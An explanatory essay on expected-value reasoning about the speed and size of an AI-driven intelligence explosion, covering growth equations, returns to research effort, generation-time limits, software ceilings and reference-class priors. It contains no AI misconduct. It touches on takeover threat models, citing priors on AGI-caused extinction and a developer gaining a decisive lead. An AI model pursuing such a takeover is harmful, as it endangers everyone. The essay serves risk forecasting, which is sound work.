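# Expected-value reasoning about the speed and size of an intelligence explosion, and how it depends on the prior

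## The growth model and the expected-value calculation

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It would come from a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and those systems do the next round of research faster or better. Nobody knows how strong the loop would be, so nobody knows how fast an explosion would go or where it would stop. People who estimate the risk still have to choose a number for the speed.

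Expected-value reasoning assigns a probability to every possible speed of an intelligence explosion, works out the harm at each speed, and averages the harms, weighted by probability. Considering only the harm at the best-guess speed usually gives the wrong answer. The result depends on the probabilities, which for an unprecedented event come in good part from judgement.

### Good's argument, and why speed matters

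The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which many later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers restates the argument as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

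Economists who have modelled the chain doubt that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that it may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds up the loop. They also define an explosion more strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The looser sense, years of progress within months, comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). It suits risk estimates better, because a process that stops far short of infinity can still move too fast for the institutions meant to govern it.

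A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code, with computing hardware held fixed. Most of the modelling concerns this case because developers can use improved software for further research almost immediately, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

Speed affects risk because dangers and defences do not accelerate equally. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. They also say that people who drop out of the research process lose the chance to notice faults in the systems it produces, and that a state or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that larger jumps between releases deprive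 society of the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. However, AI could also speed up safety research, and slow physical experiments could limit what even a superhuman system achieves in the world. The link from speed to harm is therefore uncertain, though Chan and colleagues judge the danger significant enough to warrant urgent attention.

### The research production equation

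Most quantitative work on the loop starts from an equation that economists use for innovation in general. Ord traces it to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, which in the simplest reading is the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of given hardware, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. E is research effort, the effective labour that goes into improving the software. The exponent λ (lambda) measures returns to scale in that labour. At λ = 1, twice the effort produces progress twice as fast; below 1, researchers duplicate each other's work, an effect known as stepping on toes. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which leaves the proportional growth rate on the left:

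(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

If effort stays the same, each doubling of software quality divides the growth rate by 2^β, so at β = 1 the growth rate halves. Human researchers can maintain the growth rate only if their number increases.

Full automation changes this, because the research workforce then grows with the software. On fixed hardware, software that needs half the computation per researcher can run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. The condition for acceleration follows in two steps. Substituting kA for E gives

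dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant and progress is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls and progress fades. Since β is positive, the dividing line is r = λ/β = 1.

The ratio r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When λ = 1, the increase in A^β is proportional to cumulative research effort, so once A^β is much larger than its starting value, doubling cumulative effort doubles A^β. This multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings, and r = 1/β when λ = 1. For other values of λ, r has the same meaning when research effort grows at a steady rate.

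Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains a toy version of the growth model. Identical AI researchers each write one paper a month, and a certain number of papers doubles the software's efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers the hardware can run. The first doubling takes two papers and two months. How long each later doubling takes depends on how many papers it needs.

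| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | progress fades |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | 1.71 | progress accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the last row, difficulty rises by 50% with each doubling of efficiency while the workforce doubles, so the doubling times shrink and add up to a finite total of eight months. Taken literally, the model reaches infinite efficiency at that point.

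More realistic inputs give the same pattern. Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from historical data, which puts r at about 1.39, and use a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each later doubling lasts 76% as long as the one before, so nine of them take about 17 months, by which time the pace has risen more than tenfold. The full infinite series adds up to 19 months. The equation must stop describing reality before then, because it implies infinite progress at that date, which nobody in this literature expects. The value of λ is also somewhat suspect, because anything above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect.

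Ord writes the growth exponent, the power 1 + λ − β in the automated equation, as r, which is easy to confuse with the returns to research effort, λ/β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ = β, and they are almost equal when β is near 1, but they can differ substantially elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the returns to research effort are 2 and the growth exponent is 1.5.

Much depends on the step from E to kA. The step is natural for efficiency gains, which let more copies run. For gains in ability, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A. They call this assumption potentially questionable, since one brilliant researcher may do what no number of mediocre ones can. They also leave out shortages of data and of computation for experiments. In addition, r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software must eventually reach a ceiling, and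 each turn of the loop takes time.

### From unknown speeds to expected harm

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity. The prior is an analyst's distribution before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the revised distribution afterwards, which becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through an example for r. They start from a published estimate that r has a 90% chance of lying between 0.727 and 2.094, and assume a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of r follows a bell curve. The median is then about 1.23, and the long upper tail raises the mean to about 1.30. The probability that r exceeds 1 is 74%. They present the curve as an illustration and don't claim that the prior is right.

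A probability of 74% is close to odds of three to one. Suppose a new measurement is twice as likely if r is above 1 as if r is below 1. The odds double to six to one, and the posterior probability is 86%.

The expected value of a quantity is the mean of its distribution: each possible value times its probability, added up. It need not be a value that can occur, just as the expected score of a fair die is 3.5. For harm, the calculation is

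expected harm = Σ p(s) × H(s)

where s is a possible speed, p(s) its probability and H(s) the harm if that speed comes about. When speed varies continuously, an integral, ∫ p(s) H(s) ds, takes the place of the sum. If harm means the probability of a catastrophe, H is the risk curve and the total is the overall probability of catastrophe. The formula also separates two ways in which a policy can help. Limits on automated research shift p towards slower speeds, while better safeguards lower H at a given speed.

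In an invented case with two outcomes, s is the number of years of progress, at today's pace, that fit into one calendar year. It is equally likely to be 2 or 10, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% times the square of s. The slow outcome then carries a risk of 0.8% and the fast one 20%, so the expected risk is 10.4%. Averaging the speeds first gives 6, and the risk at that speed is 7.2%, almost a third below the expected risk.

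This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. When harm rises more and more steeply with speed, the average harm is at least as large as the harm at the average speed. If harm is a coefficient times the square of speed, the gap is that coefficient times the variance, which is the mean squared distance of the speed from its average. Here the variance is 16, and 0.2% times 16 gives the missing 3.2 percentage points. If harm is linear in speed, there is no gap, and an analyst can calculate the expected harm from the average speed alone.

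When the odds are lopsided, the risk at the median or average speed can be even further below the expected risk. Suppose the slow outcome has a speed of 2 and a 90% chance, and the fast outcome has a speed of 20 and a 10% chance. The risk is 0.8% at the median speed of 2 and 2.9% at the average speed of 3.8. The expected risk is 8.7%, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the fast outcome. Raising the chance of that outcome from 10% to 20% almost doubles the expected risk, though both probabilities might seem reasonable when there is little evidence.

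The inequality can also reverse. No probability exceeds 100%, so a risk curve that climbs steeply must flatten somewhere, and where it flattens, uncertainty about speed lowers the expected risk. If the risk is 30% at a speed of 2, 80% at 6 and 90% at 10, even odds on speeds of 2 and 10 give an expected risk of 60%, compared with 80% at the average speed of 6.

Averaging the inputs also misleads for quantities other than harm. In the automated equation with r above 1, the time until the model reaches infinity is 1/(β(r−1)g), where g is today's growth rate. Suppose that β is 1, that software doubles every 4.5 months at today's rate, and that r is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.7. The wait is 65 months if r is 1.1 and 9 months if r is 1.7, an average of 37 months. At the single best guess for r, the average of 1.4, it is 16 months. That is far shorter than the average wait, but still longer than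 the wait in the fast case, for which preparations would have to be ready.

### Chance, unknown parameters and unknown models

Some of the uncertainty in these sums would remain even if λ, β and the form of the equation were known, because discoveries arrive at irregular times. Li and colleagues model this by letting improvements arrive at random, at a rate that rises as software improves, and calculate the time until growth becomes infinite. With the parameters of Chan and colleagues, and improvements that each double software quality, that time averages 19 months, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months. Smaller, more frequent improvements narrow the range. Luck affects only the date in this model, because growth explodes if r is above 1 and never does otherwise.

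Uncertainty about the parameters has larger effects than the random timing of discoveries. Under the log-normal prior for r, there is a 26% chance that no explosion occurs. If r is above 1, it may be only slightly above, and Li and colleagues find a 15% chance that the explosion then takes more than five years. When r is known to be 1.39 and only the timing of discoveries is random, that chance is less than one in a thousand. Better measurement could reduce the uncertainty about r, but not the randomness in timing.

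The equation itself may also be wrong, and a more precise estimate of r would not fix that. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research. Any such delay, even a very short one, prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time, whatever the value of r. Growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every six months. Ord reaches a similar result by changing the formula. If the rate of progress is proportional to A × log(A) rather than to a power of A, growth outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity. No power of A produces this kind of growth, because an exponent of 1 gives exponential growth and any higher exponent reaches infinity in finite time. An analyst who assumes a power law therefore rules it out before looking at any data, which is why Ord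 regards the choice of formula as "doing most of the work".

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a different mechanism. AI systems must become able to do a growing share of research tasks and also become cheaper to run on the tasks they already do, and rapid gains in one cannot make up for slow gains in the other. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulated draws, compared with the 74% chance that r is above 1 under the prior that Li and colleagues use. Some of the gap comes from different data, but the two calculations also have different conditions for an explosion.

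A full expected-value calculation has to average over luck for given parameters, over parameters for a given model, and over models:

expected harm = Σ P(model) × Σ P(parameters | model) × Σ P(speed | parameters, model) × H(speed)

The vertical bar means "given". The outermost probabilities, which are the weights on the two models just described, are the hardest to defend because no existing data set shows which weights are right. Equal weights put the chance of an explosion at about 62%. Three-to-one weights move it to 68% or 55%, depending on which model the analyst trusts more.

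## What limits an intelligence explosion: threshold, starting speed, ceiling and cycle time

Once AI does the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and not otherwise. How fast progress is at the start, how far it can go and how short each round of improvement can become are separate questions. People call all four "bounds" or "limits", although they have different effects.

| Quantity | What it determines |
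|---|---|
| Threshold (r = 1) | whether progress speeds up or fades under full automation |
| Initial speed-up | how much faster progress is just after AI takes over research than just before |
| Ceiling | how much further software can improve before it meets effective limits, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) |
| Minimum generation time | the shortest time in which one AI system can produce an improved successor |

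The end points of an analyst's interval describe what the analyst knows and do not limit the process itself. The 90% interval for r, 0.727 to 2.094, leaves a 10% chance that r lies outside it, so a true value of 2.5 would be surprising but possible. New data can narrow an interval for the ceiling without changing the ceiling itself.

### Seventeen months, nineteen months and infinity

In Chan and colleagues' example, λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 0.763 times as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. Chan and colleagues add up nine doublings because a tenfold rise in the growth rate requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5. The nine doublings take 17 months in total, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about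 five weeks.

The doubling times in the endless series add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.763) = 19 months, so all the doublings after the ninth would together take less than two months. The twentieth would take 19 hours and the thirtieth less than 80 minutes.

Chan and colleagues argue that the model must fail before then because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Economists have also tested such equations only against growth of a few percent a year, whereas software that doubles every 4.5 months grows more than sixfold in a year. Ord adds that a model can fail at its end point and still be useful before it. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude away, the equation might fit only briefly but over a very large range of capabilities.

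The figure of 19 months also depends on what "doubling time" means. Li and colleagues point out that if 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by today's growth rate, growth speeds up during the first doubling. That doubling then takes 3.9 months, and the continuous equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. The answer is 19 months only if the first doubling takes 4.5 months from start to finish.

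### Why λ is above 1, and what happens if it is not

The growth theory behind the equation restricts λ to 1 or less because of the stepping-on-toes effect. Chan and colleagues get 1.40 by averaging the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill made in 2025 for three subfields of AI research, but they give no reason for a value above 1.

They do list errors that could produce such a value. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more computation. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour by counting the people who had published in a subfield. If people in neighbouring fields contributed too, and their number grew faster, the count understates the growth in labour and overstates the productivity of each counted researcher.

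Lowering λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would put r at 0.99, just below the threshold, but that correction is probably too large. When research effort grows steadily, software grows r times as fast as effort, so historical data give a better estimate of the ratio λ/β than of either exponent alone. The table keeps r at 1.39 and lowers both exponents together.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until the series ends | Software improvement needed for a tenfold pace |
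|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 19 | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 26 | 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 49 | 15 million-fold |

The same r is compatible with very different speeds. In the last row, software has to improve by more than seven orders of magnitude before progress is ten times as fast as today, and it could reach its ceiling before then. A distribution on r alone therefore leaves out speed, which matters a good deal for risk.

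### The starting speed

All these waiting times assume that research starts at today's pace, with no immediate gain from handing it to AI, but that gain could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is a day's work for a researcher, the computing power would support 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who do research at the leading companies. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert ability would need no more computing power to run than today's.

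If the effective workforce grows 10,000-fold at once, the research equation multiplies the rate of progress by 10,000^λ. That factor is 100 if λ is 0.5, 10,000 if λ is 1, and about 400,000 if λ is 1.40, in which case software doubles every thirty seconds. A value of λ that fits past changes in the number of researchers plainly doesn't carry over to a jump this large.

One reason is that the 20 million would have to share the computing power that a few thousand people now use for experiments. It is unclear how much this matters. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. However, researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and better methods might let them extrapolate more. Automating task by task would also spread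 the gain over a longer period.

An initial speed-up divides every waiting time by the same factor but doesn't change the threshold or the ceiling. If progress becomes five times as fast on the day AI takes over, the 19 months shrink to just under four.

A large enough initial speed-up can also compress years into months when r is below 1. For example, if λ = 0.8 and β = 1, then r is 0.8. If automation makes research ten times as fast at the outset, the first doubling takes about two weeks and each later one takes 15% longer than the last. Five doublings still take only three months, compared with nearly two years at today's pace. Progress continues to slow, but society has already had to absorb those changes. The probability that r exceeds 1 therefore differs from the probability of an intelligence explosion in the looser sense.

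### Generation time

In the 19-month series, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs now take three months or more. If better researchers arrive only when a new training run finishes, the doubling times cannot keep shrinking as the equation requires. Developers may be able to avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training itself more efficient. It is unclear how much of the wait either would remove.

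Ord makes this wait, the generation time, the centre of his analysis. He first asks what growth to infinity requires when there is no wait at all. If dA/dt = f(A), the time that A needs to climb from its starting value to infinity is

∫ dA / f(A)

taken from the starting value upwards. For f(A) = A², starting at 1, the integral is 1, so growth has a vertical asymptote: A exceeds every finite level before that time. For f(A) = A × log(A), the integral has no finite value, which is why this formula never reaches infinity. To see how fast growth still is, let y be the logarithm of A. Then dy/dt = (1/A) × dA/dt = log(A) = y, so the logarithm grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. If A starts at 10, it is about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

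Such an equation could arise if each of A researchers contributed in proportion to the logarithm of A, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Ord regards this as a narrow case in continuous models, since a little duplication or a small rise in difficulty would change the type of growth.

It becomes the normal case once improvement comes in steps. If A after n rounds is Aₙ, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

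Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after any finite number of rounds. For A to grow to infinity by some date, infinitely many rounds must happen before that date, so the generation times must have a finite sum. The rounds must also add enough for A to grow without limit. Ord proves that an asymptote exists if and only if both conditions hold.

He illustrates the first condition with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But generation times can shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the first 10,000 take almost ten years.

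Larger gains per round cannot produce an asymptote if generation times shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no asymptote because generation times shrink only as 1/n. Another example has an asymptote even though the nth round adds only 1/n to A, because generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

A fixed minimum generation time rules out an asymptote, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, takes months, and replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, so he expects their gains to run out soon if the rest stays the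 same.

For a similar reason, the fixed three-month delay in Li and colleagues' model prevents progress from becoming infinite in a finite time. Progress during any three-month window is finite because it depends on a workforce that was already set when the window began. The workforce is larger in the next window, and over time the logarithm of software quality grows by a factor of r every three months. At r = 1.39, software that has improved a hundredfold would have improved ten-thousandfold about six months later and a hundred-millionfold about six months after that.

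The absence of an asymptote is therefore little reassurance about risk, because progress could still be fast enough to overwhelm any institution. Ord himself warns that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

A minimum generation time limits the pace if the gain per round is also limited. If each round doubles software quality, a minimum of one month allows 12 doublings a year, which is 4.5 times today's pace. A minimum of one week allows about 20 times today's pace, and a minimum of one day about 137 times. If each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last, progress can keep accelerating even at the minimum generation time.

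Ord considers it plausible that the proportional gain per round would stay roughly constant. Progress would then begin as exponential growth at the pace of human researchers, accelerate while automation shortened the generation time, and settle into much faster exponential growth once that time was near its minimum. Eventually it would flatten as it approached the ceiling.

### Where the ceiling might be

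The ceiling limits how much progress an explosion can compress into a shorter time. At today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, software improves by an order of magnitude in 15 months. If the ceiling is two orders of magnitude away, an explosion of any speed can compress only 2.5 years of progress at that pace. The table uses the exponents of Chan and colleagues and assumes that the equation holds until software reaches the ceiling and stops improving.

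| Ceiling (orders of magnitude) | Years of progress at today's pace | Months to reach it | Peak pace relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 11 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 2.5 | 16 | 6 times |
| 4 | 5.0 | 18.5 | 36 times |
| 6 | 7.5 | 19 | 220 times |

If the ceiling is more than two orders of magnitude away, its exact distance barely affects when an explosion would end but greatly affects the peak speed and the final capability. A rough estimate of the ceiling is therefore enough to predict when the explosion would end, but not how dangerous it would be.

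Progress would probably slow before stopping. If r falls as ideas get harder to find, acceleration ends when r reaches 1, but software is still improving at that point. The slowdown may still come late. In the standard equation for growth with a ceiling K, software at level A grows at a proportional rate of k × (1 − A/K). When A is a tenth of K, growth is still at 90% of its full rate, k, although only one order of magnitude of improvement remains.

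Physics sets firm bounds on the amount of computation, but these are of limited use in estimating the ceiling of a software intelligence explosion, which depends on how much useful thought better software can get out of the same computation. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which limits how much conventional computation a given supply of energy can support. Ord observes that the solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Using all of them would add some 11 orders of magnitude of energy, but expansion beyond the solar system would be slow.

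Past progress is the best evidence that software has room to improve. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the last decade, and perhaps sixfold a year for recent models. Over ten years, those rates would reduce the computation needed by 4.8 and 7.8 orders of magnitude. Software was evidently far from its ceiling ten years ago, but this doesn't show how much room is left.

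Software may also have less room to improve on fixed hardware than the record suggests. Chan and colleagues note that some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computation than when they train with little. If growing hardware made many past improvements possible, those improvements are a poor guide to what software could achieve with hardware held constant.

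Other limits could come sooner. Ord distinguishes the best possible neural network from the best possible software of any kind, which may be far better. Training data may also lack information about some fields, or a weakness in the system that starts an explosion may cause it to stall. Different explosions could therefore stop at different levels, and the result may not be a perfect reasoner. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not reliably predict chaotic systems.

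None of these arguments yields a number for the software ceiling. Chan and colleagues say it is uncertain how much software can still improve, so simulated forecasts draw the ceiling from a distribution.

### More copies or better researchers

In the simplest version of the model, A stands for efficiency, so an explosion produces ever more researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap. The objection is that adding researchers is different from making them more able. A million average physicists might never have produced general relativity, and a million copies of one AI system might share the same blind spots.

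Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies of a model doesn't make any of them more intelligent. Groups of people do well partly because their members have different specialities, and whether copies of one language model can benefit in the same way is an open question. Even so, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would together amount to superintelligence. Such systems would still have to wait for the results of experiments.

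To include this objection in the model, suppose that the effective workforce grows as A^s instead of in proportion to A, where s measures how much useful research labour a software improvement brings. The earlier substitution then gives growth in proportion to A^(1+sλ−β), and progress accelerates when s × r is above 1. If extra copies bring diminishing benefits, s is below 1. With r at 1.39, progress stops accelerating once s falls below 0.72.

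The objection can also imply a faster explosion. If ability matters more than the number of copies, as Chan and colleagues think possible, s would be above 1. With s at 1.3, progress would accelerate even at r = 0.8. Ord calls the copies-only model "something of a lower bound" because AI systems could always choose to work on ability as well as efficiency.

That holds only if the copies can do the research. Ord warns in the same paper that even unlimited computation might not make current AI systems good at tasks whose results nobody can check automatically. If choosing promising research directions is such a task, efficiency could rise by many orders of magnitude without making it any faster.

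## Where the probability distributions come from

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so there is no record of how often they are fast or slow. Analysts instead base their distributions on data on past AI research, loosely similar events, expert opinion, or mathematical rules meant to express ignorance. All of these involve judgement, though at different steps.

### Estimating r from past research

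If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. Forethought uses this to estimate r for algorithms of all kinds. On problems with large datasets, the median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year. Between 1970 and 2014, US programming employment grew about twelvefold and the number of computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold, which is roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an r of about 4. Forethought warns that the assumptions are questionable. Progress also varied widely around the median, with nearly half of the classes barely improving and about a quarter doubling their efficiency in less than a year.

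Ho and Whitfill, whose exponents Chan and colleagues use, estimated r for three fields of AI. They measured output by the fall in the computation needed to reach a given performance. They say they measured input by counting papers, but Chan and colleagues say they counted unique authors. They had only one average rate of efficiency growth per field, which is too little to determine λ and β, so they started with broad priors, under which exponential growth was the typical outcome, and updated them on the data. Later analysts treat the resulting intervals as data, although they partly reflect these priors.

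Computer chess has better output data, because ratings track the strength of chess programs year by year. Tadepalli reports that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated in 2024 that r was 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.1. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is based on computer vision and used in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

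| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Probability attached to the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 95% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 90% |
| Ho and Whitfill, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | 90% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 90% |
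| Tadepalli, four efficiency measures combined | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 95% |
| Forethought, value for a simulation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | none listed |
| Forethought, overall best guess | none | 1–4 | none |

Forethought also quotes older estimates by the research group Epoch AI: 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4, and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. The estimates for two fields further from current AI were 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true.

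The ranges are not directly comparable because they use different confidence levels, and this matters near the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for language models lies entirely above 1, but if the distribution is log-normal, the 95% interval runs from 0.96 to 3.57, which includes values at which progress would fade.

### What counts as progress, and what counts as effort

Tadepalli's estimate shows how much depends on the choice of data. He combines four measures of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the first in the table below and a sixth to each of the others. The growth rates are continuous, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year. He measures the growth of research effort by the growth of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year. The last column shows r calculated from each measure alone.

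| Measure of efficiency growth | Rate per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test, net of hardware gains | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computation needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computation needed for a fixed performance in image classification | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Gains from innovations that work equally well at any scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

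The last figure comes from experiments in which researchers retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The other gains depended on scale, so they might not continue on fixed hardware.

Tadepalli averages the four rates to get 0.92 and puts a log-normal distribution around that average. The distribution's width is the average of the uncertainties within the sources, so it leaves out the disagreement between them. Its 95% interval, 0.42 to 2.02, is far above the lowest estimate, 0.09, so that estimate gets practically no chance of being right. An analyst who gave that estimate a one-in-six chance would need a distribution with a second peak near 0.09.

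The choice of research input matters as much. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using staff growth as the denominator, with his average for efficiency, r would be 4.4. If experiments count as an input alongside staff, effort grows at 1.15 a year and r falls to 0.80. The data also cover different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, but the data on running costs cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

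Publication counts leave out work in neighbouring fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections (links that let information skip layers of a network), which came largely from computer vision. Counts of company staff also leave out academic research. If academic effort grew more slowly than company staff, the estimate of r is too low.

Other corrections are judgements about what the data miss. Forethought thinks improvements made after the main training run might raise r by up to a factor of two, and gains in ability might plausibly raise it by another factor of two. Applying both in full to the 1.4 for computer vision would give 5.6, but Forethought's best guess is a more cautious 1 to 4. To allow for fixed hardware, Forethought then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2.

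Making the same correction with a formula reduces r by more. Suppose that research output is proportional to K^ε × L^(1−ε), where K is computation for experiments, L is labour and ε is the share of output attributable to K. If K stays fixed while automated labour grows, the condition for acceleration becomes (1−ε) × r > 1. Ho and Whitfill put ε at about two thirds, based on the share of research spending that goes on computation. That cuts every estimate to a third of its value. The estimate of 1.89 becomes 0.63, and even the upper end of the language-model interval falls to 1.07. The formula assumes that spending shares measure how useful each input is and that the shares stay the same when labour becomes abundant. Either assumption could fail during an explosion, but the choice between the two corrections can decide whether the corrected r is above 1.

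### Reference classes

Another way to form a prior is to ask how often similar events had a given outcome. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* does this for the risk that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction by 2070. Its priors range from 0.01% to about 17%, with averages between about 0.03% and 4% depending on the method.

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of species more intelligent than those already present. About half of the species of large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, which suggests a prior of 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The rate is about 6% when averaged over all eight, and 0.1% when averaged over about 450 species of primate. All three calculations use the same fossil evidence and differ only in which group of species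 the analyst regards as comparable to superhuman AI.

Other classes give very different numbers. Known threats such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons give a weighted average of about 0.005% over fifty years, while past inventions that might have seemed threatening give about 4%. Freitas-Groff's overall average for the fifty-year risk is 3.75% using the arithmetic mean and 0.03% using the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the odds. Very low estimates affect the geometric mean much more. For example, the geometric mean of 10% and 0.001% is 0.1%, while their arithmetic mean is 5%.

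Critics call the procedure "reference-class tennis" because each side can answer one comparison with another. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparisons a person must accept to reach a high or low estimate. He presents the results as starting points to adjust. His reply is fair, but the results range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, so the choice of estimate still depends mostly on judgement.

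These priors concern total harm, so they don't supply p(s), the distribution over speeds in the expected-harm formula. An analyst can use them to check whether a calculated total is plausible, but not to estimate how much harm a policy would prevent by slowing an explosion, because they combine fast and slow outcomes.

The economist Robin Hanson used past jumps in economic growth as a reference class for the speed of a future one. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided two million years of economic history into hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times as fast as the one before. If an economy that doubles every 20 years sped up by the same factor, it would double about every ten weeks. The sequence contains only two such transitions, and it describes world output, which may grow much more slowly than AI software. Hanson regarded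 it as weak evidence about the future.

### Inferring a chance from a record of failures

A prior can also start from the number of times something could have happened and did not. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance p of bringing an event, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After n years without the event, the density of p is proportional to (1−p)ⁿ, and its mean is

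1/(n + 2)

This mean is the probability that the event happens next year. If the count starts in 1956, when AI research became a field of its own, there have been 70 years without an intelligence explosion. The chance for the next year is then 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of another ten years without one is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

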